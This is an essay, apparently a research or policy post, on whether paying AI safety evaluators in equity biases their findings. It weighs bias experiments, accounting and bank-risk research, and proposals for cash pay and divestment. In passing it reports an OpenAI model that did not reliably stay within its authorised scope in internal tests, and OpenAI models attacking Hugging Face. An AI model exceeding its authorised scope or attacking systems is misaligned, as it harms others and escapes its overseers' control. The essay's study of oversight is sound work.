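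Personal integrity is an incomplete safeguard because an evaluator's shares may affect what she honestly believes. Suppose a model fails to break into a hardened computer system in nine attempts out of ten. She could reasonably conclude either that it lacks the skill or that the one success shows what it could do with better supporting software. If she looks for flaws only in the successful attempt, she may reach the conclusion that suits her financially without writing anything she thinks is false. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, attribute the bias in their experiments to this kind of selective evaluation.

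Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use what they call "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, an investigator who searches an evaluator's emails for signs of dishonesty may find none, even if owning shares changed the evaluator's finding.

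Warning people about the bias does little to reduce it. Spamann reminded half the students in his last two classes that they should now answer as neutral observers, and the reminder had no detectable effect. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, report a similar result from their earlier work. People who learned about the bias expected to see it in their opponents but thought they themselves were immune.

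The same researchers had more success when they asked people to list the weaknesses in their own case, in a test with 98 business students and the same motorcycle lawsuit. Among pairs who made no list, the plaintiff's guess at the award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. Among pairs who listed their weaknesses, the average gap was $4,676 and 4% failed to settle.

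An AI developer could copy this with little effort by requiring an evaluator to write out the best case that a model has crossed a threshold before she concludes that it has not. The benefit might be smaller than in the experiment, because the instructions also told students that judges' awards tend to disappoint both sides. Some students may have changed their guesses because of that hint.

### Executives' shares and misleading accounts

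Outside laboratory experiments, most of the evidence concerns chief executives and company accounts. Reported profit includes accruals, which are gains and costs recorded before any cash changes hands. If a company sells goods on credit, for example, someone has to estimate how many customers will pay. An optimistic estimate raises this year's profit and may raise the share price.

Bergstresser and Philippon (2006), in *CEO incentives and earnings management*, studied whether chief executives with more equity make more use of this discretion. They took data on listed American companies, with nearly 9,000 yearly observations, and measured how much of each chief executive's potential pay depended on the share price:

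incentive ratio = *G* / (*G* + salary + bonus)

where *G* is the amount the executive would gain if the share price rose by 1%. The average was about 25%. An evaluator with a salary of $400,000, no bonus and $13 million in shares would have almost the same ratio, since a 1% rise would bring her $130,000. Some long-serving staff at AI developers may therefore be as exposed to the share price as the chief executives in this study.

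Companies with higher ratios had larger accruals. In years when accruals were high, chief executives also exercised unusually many options, and they and other insiders sold unusually many shares. One would expect this pattern if executives were inflating profits and then selling. Bergstresser and Philippon give Xerox as an example. After the SEC sued it in 2002, the company cut its reported revenue for 1997 to 2001 by $2.1 billion. Its chief executive had exercised options worth more than $20 million in those years.

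High accruals can also have legitimate causes, so other researchers have counted how often companies had to correct their accounts. Burns and Kedia (2006), in *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, found that such corrections were more common when the value of the chief executive's options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for ordinary or restricted shares.

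Two other studies also link stock options to financial misreporting. Harris and Bromiley (2005) compared companies that had misrepresented their finances with similar companies that had not, and found that a high proportion of pay in options made misrepresentation more likely. Zhang, Bartol and colleagues (2008), in *CEOs on the Edge*, found more earnings manipulation among chief executives who owned fewer shares and among those with many out-of-the-money options, which are options to buy shares at more than the current price.

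Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) came to a different conclusion in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*. They matched chief executives who had different amounts of equity but worked in similar circumstances, and found no sign that more equity led to more irregularities. If anything, companies whose chief executives had stronger equity incentives had fewer.

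### Why the studies disagree

One explanation is that certain companies tend both to pay in equity and to misreport. Suppose that 20% of fast-growing companies misreport and 5% of mature ones do, whatever they pay their chief executives, and that fast-growing companies pay more in equity. A researcher might then see these invented figures:

| | Chief executive has much equity | Chief executive has little equity |
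|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing companies | 16 of 80 misreport | 4 of 20 misreport |
| Mature companies | 1 of 20 misreports | 4 of 80 misreport |
| All companies | 17 of 100 misreport | 8 of 100 misreport |

In the table, misreporting is twice as common overall where the chief executive has much equity, even though equity has no effect. Among fast-growing companies alone, the misreporting rate is 20% in both columns. The studies that found a link adjusted for differences between companies, but a regression can adjust badly if the companies differ greatly or if growth affects accounts irregularly. Matching handles these cases better than regression.

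Matching can also hide a real effect. If equity encourages chief executives to pursue rapid growth, and rapid growth makes misreporting more tempting, then comparing only companies that grew equally fast leaves part of the harm from equity out of the estimate. Executives with exceptionally large stakes may have no good match and drop out of the comparison. Neither method can account for unmeasured differences, such as an executive's appetite for risk.

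The studies also use different measures of manipulation. Large accruals include honest estimates at growing companies, while corrections and enforcement cases include only manipulation that someone caught.

The type of equity probably explains some of the disagreement too. Someone with an option gains from a large rise in the share price but cannot lose more than the option is worth, so she may welcome a gamble that a shareholder would avoid. Later research involving Armstrong separated this effect from the ordinary benefit of a higher share price. Knowledge at Wharton reports that equity that rewarded risk-taking was associated with more misreporting. The link came mainly from the terms of the option grants, and less from later changes in the share price. Armstrong and his colleague Taylor warned against overreacting to the finding.

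The accounting research is less worrying for Anthropic than it first appears, because Anthropic's outstanding options behave almost like shares and give their holders little more reason to take risks than shares would. Options with an exercise price close to today's share price would carry more of the risk these studies identify.

A chief executive who invents profits deceives shareholders and may lose heavily when they find out, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company. Evidence that shareholding discourages accounting fraud therefore does not show that it discourages putting the public at risk.

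### Company lawyers and bank risk officers

Company lawyers are more like safety staff than chief executives are, because they too are supposed to restrain the business. In *Executive Lawyers*, Morse, Wang and Wu (2016) found that compliance breaches fell by about half when American companies brought a lawyer into top management. However, equity incentives that drew lawyers towards business strategy weakened their work as gatekeepers.

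The lawyers may have lacked time for compliance rather than ignored breaches to protect their shares. A company that wants a lawyer to negotiate acquisitions may offer her more equity and leave her less time for compliance. An AI developer that gives its safety officer commercial duties could have the same problem even if she owned no shares. The companies in the study also set the lawyers' pay for their own reasons, rather than as part of an experiment. Field experiments that change how gatekeepers are paid are rare, but researchers ran one with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

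Bank risk officers are perhaps the closest comparison, because they too judge unlikely but very large losses. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at American bank holding companies. The index included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it.

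Cautious banks may be more likely both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to lend carefully, so the officer's power may not have caused the difference. If it did, a safety officer needs authority as well as independence from the share price. The index also counts high pay as a sign of standing, whether it comes in cash or shares. Cutting a safety officer's equity without replacing it with other pay could reduce both her conflict of interest and her influence.

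OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would probably score poorly on such an index, because it only advises and leadership reappoints its members. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer would score much better, because he and the chief executive make the final determination on most Risk Reports. But if a co-founder still holds the post, he has a stake of around $20 billion. He would then have both the authority that Ellul and Yerramilli associate with lower risk and the kind of incentive that Morse, Wang and Wu associate with weaker oversight.

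### Pauses and loosened promises

Public decisions by AI developers seem to support both sides of the argument. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

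OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6 Astra's successor may not show that people with equity can still be strict, because a shareholder who cared only about money might have done the same. OpenAI could go on selling GPT-6 Astra, so holding back the new model might have cost shareholders only 1% of the company's value. If an incident would have cut that value by 30%, holding back would have been profitable if the chance of an incident exceeded 3.3%. The chance could well be higher than that for a model that goes beyond its instructions in tests. OpenAI's models had already attacked Hugging Face in July, and another attack could have brought lawsuits and new regulation.

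Anthropic's decision does not clearly show that a financial stake changes judgement. Staff owned valuable shares, and a tender offer followed in April, but someone without shares could have supported the change for the reason Anthropic implied, which is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. This is close to the belief on which the founders built Anthropic. A spokesperson said in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that the company wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially and to make AI companies compete on safety. Anyone who believes that has a reason to keep up with rivals, with or without shares.

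Anthropic's staff are also self-selected, which makes the effect of equity even harder to isolate. People who think the company's approach is reckless are less likely to join and more likely to leave, as Jacob Coxon did. Those who remain would probably support many of its decisions even if it paid them only in cash. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed, but researchers with that opinion are unlikely to be writing Anthropic's Risk Reports.

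Changes in Anthropic's own decisions over time are weak evidence that equity affects judgement. The company loosened a pledge in February and delayed training its next model in November 2026, when its shares were worth more than three times as much as in April. This is the reverse of what one might expect if larger holdings simply made people more lenient. But the difference can't be attributed to equity, because by November Anthropic had also seen a summer of serious AI incidents and was asking for laws that would slow its rivals.

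Outsiders also see an unrepresentative set of decisions. A pause or a rewritten policy makes the news, while an evaluator's choice to accept a doubtful test result usually stays inside the company. Equity could strongly affect hundreds of these small judgements without ever changing a major public decision, or it could affect none of them.

### What safety staff say about money

Nobody appears to have published a survey in 2025 or 2026 asking safety staff at AI developers whether their equity affected their findings. The available statements don't address this directly. Greg Brockman testified about the size of his OpenAI stake, but not about how it influenced a compliance judgement. Coxon has spoken openly about keeping his OpenAI shares, but he did not judge compliance.

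Three former Anthropic employees and two people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. That could happen because new staff have different priorities, managers are busier or employees are watching the share price. These accounts don't establish that anybody softened a finding for money.

A survey would help, but staff might honestly underestimate how much their shares influence them. The agents in the valuation experiment admitted to only about an eighth of the gap between the two sides, even though they had no reputation or job to protect. A survey could get more reliable answers by asking what staff have observed, such as whether a manager has ever mentioned a share sale when discussing the date of a test.

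### How closely AI evaluation resembles these cases

The experiments probably apply best where the evidence is ambiguous. The lawsuit and the accounting cases left room for opinion, as the wording of safety frameworks does. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists the difficulty of measuring compliance among the obstacles even an outside reviewer would face. When an automated test has a pass mark set in advance, somebody still chooses the test and decides whether the model performed as well as it could.

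AI evaluators also learn less from their mistakes than accountants do. If an accountant wrongly assumes that all customers will pay, the unpaid bills eventually reveal the error. If an evaluator wrongly accepts a 1% chance of a catastrophe, no catastrophe happens 99 times out of 100, and she may become more confident in her judgement. Errors about a model's ordinary abilities are easier to discover, because customers and outside researchers try out the model after its release.

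Homewood and colleagues also point out that the people who carry out a safety framework know far more about it than anyone else, including their own directors and senior managers. This makes it hard for others to correct a biased judgement by these staff. Adding reviewers helps if their errors differ, but reviewers who all hold shares in the company may all be biased in the same direction.

The effect of much larger stakes is less clear. A holding of several million dollars should create a stronger temptation than a $3 bonus. But Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman suggest that money may distort private beliefs less than loyalty does, because people can admit to themselves that they took a position for the money and so don't have to convince themselves it was true. A large holding might therefore lead to more deliberate leniency without much sincere bias. It might also make an evaluator so aware of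 her conflict that she takes extra care.

The role that a company gives its safety staff could offset some of the pressure from their shares. If 40 minutes as a mock lawyer can change a student's prediction, years of looking for dangerous abilities may lead evaluators to see danger in doubtful results. This depends on them thinking of themselves as the people who look for problems. OpenAI's merger of safety and research could weaken that role if evaluators come to see themselves as part of the team that builds the model.

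A developer could test much of this on its own staff by giving evaluators records from past tests and telling a random half that the model was the company's own and the other half that it was a competitor's. If evaluators were more lenient towards their own company's model, the developer could check whether the difference was greater among those with larger holdings. This second comparison would be less certain, because early employees have more shares and also differ in other ways. The study would not have to be very large, since Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman detected an eight-point difference with 130 auditors who judged five cases each.

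## Paying safety evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl proposed in September 2024 that AI developers pay cash instead of equity to the people who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. He argued that nearly all staff at these companies receive a large part of their pay in equity, so almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger could lose a huge sum by doing so.

Scholl presented the idea as a basic precaution that companies could take without solving any hard technical problem. If paying cash costs little more and does no harm, even a modest chance that equity biases safety findings would justify the switch, without proof that it has ever changed one. The main objections are therefore about harm that cash might do.

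### Costly alarms

The strongest objection to cash pay, according to one commenter, is that colleagues may take an evaluator's alarm less seriously if she is on a fixed salary and loses no money by raising it. If she owned as much equity as they do, she would lose money by raising an alarm that stopped a launch, and her willingness to take that loss would show them that she means it.

This is right about alarms but leaves out what happens when the evaluator stays quiet. To use invented figures, suppose evaluators assess 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous, and those with equity are more reluctant to report a problem, whether or not it is real.

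| | Evaluators receive cash | Evaluators receive equity |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models they report | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Safe models they wrongly report | 90 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Chance that a reported model is dangerous | 50% | 74% |
| Chance that an unreported model is dangerous | 1.2% | 5.4% |

Evaluators who hold equity raise fewer false alarms in this example, so their alarms are more convincing. But they also miss 50 dangerous models instead of 10, so a clean report is much less reassuring. A company can check a false alarm with more tests, but it releases the models that its evaluators wrongly clear. Unless false alarms are very expensive, the company should prefer evaluators who raise alarms too often.

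Whether a warning is more convincing because it costs the person giving it money also depends on who hears it. In a later discussion, one participant suggested that an employee might persuade colleagues by pointing out that the bad news hurts her shares as much as theirs. Outsiders are harder to persuade this way because many believe that AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. They may trust a warning more if the person giving it has no shares.

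Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested equity when he resigned from Anthropic, and he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". An evaluator on a cash salary could say the same while still in her job, although she would not have given anything up to say it.

The commenter also worried that if the company pays evaluators differently from other staff, engineers may doubt their loyalty and come to see them as members of a rival camp. Colleagues are more likely to see evaluators as part of the group, and to accept a decision that costs everyone money, if the evaluators are employed on ordinary terms.

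Scholl replied that under sound risk management, the outcome should not depend on how loyal an evaluator seems or how much money she has lost. He thought the evaluator should estimate the risk objectively, and the company should then take actions that it has, ideally, set in advance.

The commenter agreed but did not expect companies to meet that standard, and thought the right actions would be hard to define in advance even in good conditions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice, so an evaluator there often has to persuade people who are free to ignore her.

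But the loyalty that helps an evaluator persuade her colleagues can also bias her. In the valuation experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, agents favoured their own client even when paid a fixed fee. An evaluator who feels slightly apart from the people building the model may be less persuasive but more accurate. Which effect matters more depends on whether companies fail mainly because evaluators keep quiet or because managers don't listen, and cash will not help much if the problem is managers.

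Given their understanding of the actual companies, the commenter nevertheless wrote that developers should pay risk evaluators in cash. They thought equity would be a reasonable choice for evaluators who were incorruptible and cared only about the good of the world.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept equity

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was leaving a grant-maker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. He acknowledged that equity could make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his spending so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, but recognised that some risk remained.

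Scholl asked Carlsmith why he felt comfortable taking equity at all. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, and especially serious for leaders, who have more equity and more influence. He said it could bias an employee's beliefs, or lead someone whose beliefs were accurate to put shareholders' interests above the world's.

He accepted the equity anyway, partly because he could donate the money. He thought many people who share his concern with doing good should be glad on balance that some Anthropic staff had accepted their shares, depending on how much they donated and to what. He also valued the security and freedom the money would bring, including the ability to fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children.

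Planning to donate equity may be a good reason to accept it, but it does not make the person holding it more impartial. Someone who intends to give away $10 million in shares still wants them to be worth $10 million, and may find it easier to justify protecting their value because the money is for a good cause.

Carlsmith was unsure which general rule would be best. Companies could pay all staff in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay comparable with other staff's. If companies did neither, safety staff could refuse equity individually, but they would then earn much less than the people building the models. He worried that this would put off strong researchers who care about both safety and money.

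Scholl's proposal has an advantage over relying on evaluators to give up equity voluntarily. An evaluator who turns down equity normally takes a large pay cut, and only her employer can offer her the same value in cash. If companies expected evaluators to refuse equity without replacing it, they would fill these posts with people who are already rich or unusually selfless, and might not find enough of them.

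Carlsmith also pointed out that a cash salary can distort judgement, because an employee who relies on it may avoid annoying the people who could take it away. An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion said that friends, status and social surroundings distorted their views far more than equity did. The employee could not remember ever thinking about their shares when arguing for something commercially costly. Another participant answered that people are often unaware of what influences them. The experiments on sincere bias support that answer, but they also support the employee's view that loyalty can matter more than money.

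Carlsmith described his decision as provisional and said he might later sell or give up the equity. He does not appear to have announced a change. If Anthropic's usual six-month cliff applied to him, his first shares vested in about May 2026. The shares are worth much more now than when he made the decision, so giving them up would cost him more.

### What it would cost

In the 2024 discussion, one participant estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at the large AI developers earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. At the midpoint of $850,000, the equity is worth about $567,000. Paying 50 evaluators that amount in cash instead would cost about $28 million a year.

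Pay at the top of the field has probably risen since then, but few companies publish enough to show by how much. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, the officer in charge of preparing for severe risks, at $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI did not give the value of the equity. If equity again made up two thirds of the total, it would be worth $1.11 million a year.

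Anthropic's accounts suggest a higher figure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that most of the company's restricted stock units vest over four years. Dividing the $23.7 billion in unrecognised expense for these units by the average of 2.1 years gives about $11.3 billion a year, or $2.13 million for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees.

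| Basis for the estimate | Equity per evaluator per year | 50 evaluators | 200 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the 2024 discussion | $567,000 | $28 million | $113 million |
| OpenAI's advertised salary in December 2025, with equity at two thirds of the total | $1.11 million | $56 million | $222 million |
| Anthropic's average stock-unit expense in 2026 | $2.13 million | $106 million | $426 million |

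The figure from Anthropic's accounts is the most recent but the roughest. It is an average across the whole company, so a few very large grants to senior researchers could raise it well above what a typical evaluator receives. The expense is also uneven over time, and some of it is for people who are not employees. The company's $2.2 billion stock expense for the first half of 2026 would be an even worse guide, because Anthropic had not yet begun to count its restricted stock units.

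Even the highest estimate for 50 evaluators, $106 million, is small beside Anthropic's resources. It is less than 0.1% of the $112.4 billion in cash and similar assets that Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* says the company had at the end of June 2026. It also equals about 14 hours of revenue at the third quarter's rate, which thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts at $16.8 billion for the three months.

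One participant in the discussion wanted companies to stop giving equity to any technical, policy or strategy staff, so that more people could watch for danger without a financial reason to ignore it. This would cost far more than paying only evaluators in cash. Replacing the stock units of everyone at Anthropic would cost about $11.3 billion a year, a tenth of the company's cash in June. A start-up with little cash could not afford this. Limiting the plan to evaluators avoids most of the expense, but leaves their managers and colleagues with the same financial interest in a launch.

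Paying evaluators in cash costs shareholders less extra than the table suggests, because paying in equity also costs them money. When a company gives an evaluator $1 million in new shares, existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company. Paying her $1 million in cash instead avoids that dilution but leaves the company with less money. The extra cost is whatever premium the evaluator demands for giving up the chance that her shares will rise.

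That premium could be large at a company people expect to grow quickly. An evaluator who took $567,000 in cash instead of Anthropic shares in April 2026 would have seen a colleague's equivalent shares reach about $1.8 million by the November listing. Making up the difference afterwards would tie her pay to the share price again, so the company would have to agree on a premium in advance. A 25% premium, for example, would raise the cost of 50 evaluators at 2024 pay from $28 million to $35 million.

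Paying evaluators in cash would also change who applies. People who expect the shares to triple will prefer jobs that include them, so a cash-only job will attract more applicants who doubt the company's prospects or want a secure income. Some doubt is useful in an evaluator. But if the best engineers all avoid the job, the company may be left with independent evaluators who can't design tests that draw out what the model can do.

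### What cash leaves in place

An evaluator paid only in cash still risks her career by objecting, but has no shares whose gain in value could offset that risk. This can make cash worse than equity when caution would benefit shareholders. In the earlier example, an evaluator with $4 million in shares expected to gain $14,000 in share value by objecting, against a career cost of $8,000. With only cash, she would expect to lose $8,000.

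Paying evaluators in cash instead of shares helps when a catastrophe is unlikely and shareholders gain from release. Suppose release carries a 1% chance of an accident that wipes out the company, while a delay cuts the share price by 5%. An evaluator with $2 million in shares, whose objection has a one in twenty chance of deciding the outcome, expects to lose $4,000 on her shares by objecting, in addition to the $8,000 career cost. Replacing her shares with cash would remove a third of the financial pressure not to object. An officer with the same holding who makes the final decision expects to lose $80,000 on the shares, so cash would remove about nine tenths of the pressure.

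Cash pay needs to come with job protection to make junior evaluators more independent. A company might let only a board committee fire an evaluator, or promise to pay out the rest of her contract if it fires her without proving misconduct. Without such protection, a larger salary could make her more cautious about upsetting managers, because she would have more to lose.

Companies use share vesting partly to keep staff, and could do the same with cash by promising an evaluator, say, $2 million over four years. The promise would hold its value if the share price fell. But if she lost the unpaid part when dismissed, she would have the same reason to please her managers as someone with unvested shares. The company could avoid this by cancelling the payments only if she resigned for another job or committed serious misconduct.

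### Deciding who gets cash and when

A company would first have to decide who counts as an evaluator. In the 2024 discussion, a participant suggested leadership, safety staff and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Job titles don't reliably identify evaluators, because an engineer on a product team may choose the software a test uses, or a lawyer may decide whether the framework covers a model. A better rule would include anyone who designs a required test, writes or can change its findings, recommends how to respond to them, or interprets the commitment.

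This rule could cover hundreds of people at a developer that spreads safety work across teams, as OpenAI does. A narrower list would cost less, but managers could evade it by reassigning doubtful judgements to people not on it. The company could limit this by recording who influenced each finding and checking at the end of the year whether anyone outside the list had repeatedly influenced findings.

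Paying evaluators in cash does not change their stake in shares they already own. If an evaluator has $5 million in equity and would have received another $567,000 in shares this year, switching her to cash still leaves her with $5 million at stake, only about a tenth less than she would have had. The proposal works best for new recruits. Early employees would also have to sell their existing shares to remove the conflict.

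The company could convert an evaluator's unvested shares into cash payments. For example, it could replace a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years with 48 fixed monthly payments of about $83,000. It should value the grant at the average share price over several weeks, since an evaluator who knew the conversion date would otherwise want good news just before it. She should also convert before she begins assessing a model, because afterwards she might know something that would move the price.

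Paying evaluators in cash is more complicated when staff change teams, and some of those Anthropic has moved into safety work may later return to building models. If the company promised to restore the shares an evaluator had given up, she would still have an interest in the share price while evaluating. It could instead give her a new grant when she returned, set in dollars and converted into shares at that day's price. A lower price would then get her more shares, so she would have no reason to protect the price while evaluating.

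An evaluator paid in cash might still want to please the managers who would decide on her return to engineering. A short cooling-off period could help. During it, she would still be paid in cash and would join a team whose models she had not assessed. But if this made it much harder to move back, good engineers might refuse to spend even a year on safety testing.

Bonuses can bring the conflict back even if staff hold no shares. Suppose an officer's $400,000 cash bonus halves if the company misses its revenue target, and holding back a model would certainly cause a miss. Holding it back would then cost her $200,000, twice what she would lose on $2 million of shares if the price fell by 5%. Profit-sharing, raises tied to the company's growth and bonus pools for successful launches have a similar effect.

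A bonus for good evaluation would avoid this conflict of interest if people outside the product teams awarded it. They could consider whether the evaluator planned the tests before seeing the results, described the tests' limits honestly and answered her critics. They should not count how many models she blocked, because that would give her a financial reason to be too strict.

### Officers who approve releases

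Scholl's wording covers the people who decide on releases, but paying them in cash from now on would barely change their financial interests. Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic is worth around $20 billion, so replacing $2 million of new equity with cash would hardly reduce his exposure to the share price.

Paying only evaluators in cash can improve the evidence that reaches the officers who decide whether to release a model. An evaluator with no shares may be more willing to write that a model has crossed a threshold, and her written finding makes it harder for an officer to claim later that nobody warned him. He can still reject the finding, ask for another test or interpret the lab's safety commitment in a way that permits release.

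Release decisions also involve people who aren't usually called evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, Google DeepMind submits its plans for responding to dangerous abilities to internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, for approval. Anthropic's board reviews risk determinations and deployment decisions. If a company paid its test engineers in cash but left the members of such bodies on equity, it would remove the conflict only from the people with less power.

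### How bank regulators treat risk staff

Bank regulators have faced a similar problem, because banks employ risk officers to restrain traders and lenders whose bonuses depend on doing more business. After the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, published its *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009). The third principle requires staff in financial and risk control to be independent, have enough authority, and receive pay that is "independent of the business areas they oversee" and fits their importance to the firm.

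According to the commentary on the principle's pay rule, risk officers lose their independence if short-term results strongly affect their pay. If the bank pays them too little, it may not attract good people, and those it does attract may lack authority. Staff in the business areas should not influence what risk officers earn. An AI developer that followed this advice would stop product leaders from deciding evaluators' bonuses and would pay evaluators about as much as the engineers whose models they test.

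The principles do not require cash pay. Under them, a bank's total bonus pool should be linked to the performance of the whole firm, and the mix of cash and equity can vary with the employee's role if the firm can explain it. A bank's risk officer may therefore own its shares, so bank rules support Scholl's proposal less than they first appear to.

But the same rule has a different effect at an AI developer. A large bank has many businesses, so an officer who restrains one trading desk may hardly affect the bank's share price. At Anthropic or OpenAI, the business an evaluator oversees is nearly the whole company. Equity therefore ties her pay directly to the business she judges, which the third principle is meant to prevent. The comparison with a bank works better for Google DeepMind, because Alphabet has other large businesses.

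Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, staff in independent control functions should receive mostly fixed pay, and any variable pay should not compromise their objectivity. An AI developer could apply this by paying an evaluator a high salary and a small bonus for the quality of her work.

Guidance from the Federal Reserve and other American agencies also covers the incentives of the people taking the risks. The agencies expect large banks to have formal procedures for managers, control staff and, where appropriate, the board to review incentive pay. Safety staff at an AI developer could likewise check whether engineers' bonuses reward finishing a model before the tests are complete.

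The Financial Stability Forum doubted that firms would change on their own, because a bank that reformed its pay might lose staff to rivals, and firms might not follow through on good intentions without outside pressure. Regulators therefore took on the job of enforcing the principles. The Financial Stability Board, which succeeded the Forum, later reported that all its member jurisdictions had implemented the principles for the banks they considered significant.

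AI developers compete just as hard for staff, but a rich company could afford to adopt a plan limited to safety evaluators on its own. Regulation would matter more for a plan that covered all technical staff, because a company that withdrew everyone's equity while its rivals still offered it could lose much of its workforce.

### The EU code and current practice

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, includes a measure on promoting a healthy risk culture. Under this measure, the incentives and independence of staff who assess risks should encourage them to judge without bias. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites examples of promoting such a culture, including letting staff challenge decisions internally and regularly telling them about whistleblower protection.

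The measure does not require developers to pay safety evaluators in cash. A developer could argue that it complies through anonymous reporting and a separate reporting line, while still paying evaluators in shares. A regulator could reasonably ask how the company had dealt with the bias that shares might cause, but would have less to rely on than a bank regulator, who can point to a specific principle about control staff's pay.

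A developer could commit to paying safety evaluators only in cash by putting the rule in its safety framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, has drafted an example framework based on the code, which includes a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. A developer could use that section to state which staff receive only cash and who sets their bonuses. Outsiders could then hold it to that promise, as they can to a promise about testing.

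Equity still appears to be a normal part of pay for safety work. In the 2024 discussion, a participant pointed to job listings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that included equity for such staff. OpenAI also included equity when it advertised for a head of preparedness, one of the most important safety posts in the industry, 15 months after Scholl's proposal.

Job advertisements would not reveal a private agreement to pay a particular evaluator in cash, or a later change to her contract. As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish how it pays its most senior executives, but not how it pays the employees who run its safety tests.

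## Divestment, recusal, charitable pledges and pay tied to safety

Paying evaluators in cash leaves them and their superiors with the shares they already own. A developer could require both groups to sell their shares, keep them out of certain decisions or encourage them to give the shares away. It could also publish what they own, or change their pay so that they lose money when a model proves dangerous.

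### Selling the shares

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code bars executive-branch employees from participating "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that will affect their own financial interests, so many officials must either give up an investment or stay out of a decision. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that an employee's interests include those of her spouse, her minor children and any organisation she serves as a director or employee. The ban applies only if the matter and the interest have a close causal link. Regulations have also long exempted small holdings in listed companies, typically up to $15,000, which would buy 180 Anthropic shares at the offer price.

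An official with a larger holding can step aside, seek a waiver or sell. Selling could mean a large tax bill, so Congress lets officials postpone the tax. Suppose an official paid $100,000 for shares now worth $2 million. At the top federal rate of 23.8%, an ordinary sale would cost her about $452,000 in tax. If she obtains a certificate of divestiture before selling and puts the $2 million into government bonds or an approved diversified fund within 60 days of the sale, she owes nothing yet. Under the basis rule in FindLaw's *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, the new investment keeps the old cost of $100,000 for tax purposes, so she normally pays when she sells it. The Office of Government Ethics' *Public Financial Disclosure, Conflicts of Interest, and Certificates of Divestiture* (1990) gives the purpose as minimising the burden of government service.

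Employees of AI developers can't get these certificates. Even part-time experts whom the government hires as "special" employees are ineligible, according to the text published by GPO (2015), although section 208 applies to them. If a developer wanted its evaluators to sell their holdings, it could pay the resulting tax, or Congress could extend the deferral to people who must sell under a safety rule.

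The federal treatment of spouses would matter at Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky. He joined the company in 2025 and has worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both sold shares in the April tender offer, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Her listed holding, which includes his options and stock units, was still worth about $19.8 billion at the offer price after the listing. Under a rule like section 208, her shares would disqualify him from a judgement affecting the share price even if he owned nothing himself. A rule covering only each employee's own shares would miss most of his conflict.

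Divestment works best for an evaluator at a listed company who holds a few million dollars in shares. She can sell them within months under a preset plan, with little effect on the share price. At OpenAI, which is private, she would have to wait for a tender offer or persuade the company to buy her out. In either case, the company would have to stop granting her new shares, or she would need to keep selling.

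### A founder with $20 billion

When Henry Paulson left Goldman Sachs to become Treasury Secretary in 2006, he sold nearly $500 million of the bank's shares. Jared Kaplan's remaining stake in Anthropic is worth about 40 times as much. If nearly all of it is taxable gain, selling it would cost him about $4.7 billion in federal tax alone.

His 239 million shares equal about a quarter of those sold in the offering. The company sold 956 million and the founders more than 23 million, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The seven founders together still hold about 1.67 billion shares, or 1.7 times the number sold. A rule that made them all sell at once could push the price down sharply and cost every employee money. The founders' lock-up would also require a forced sale to happen in stages, unless the banks that ran the offering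 released them early.

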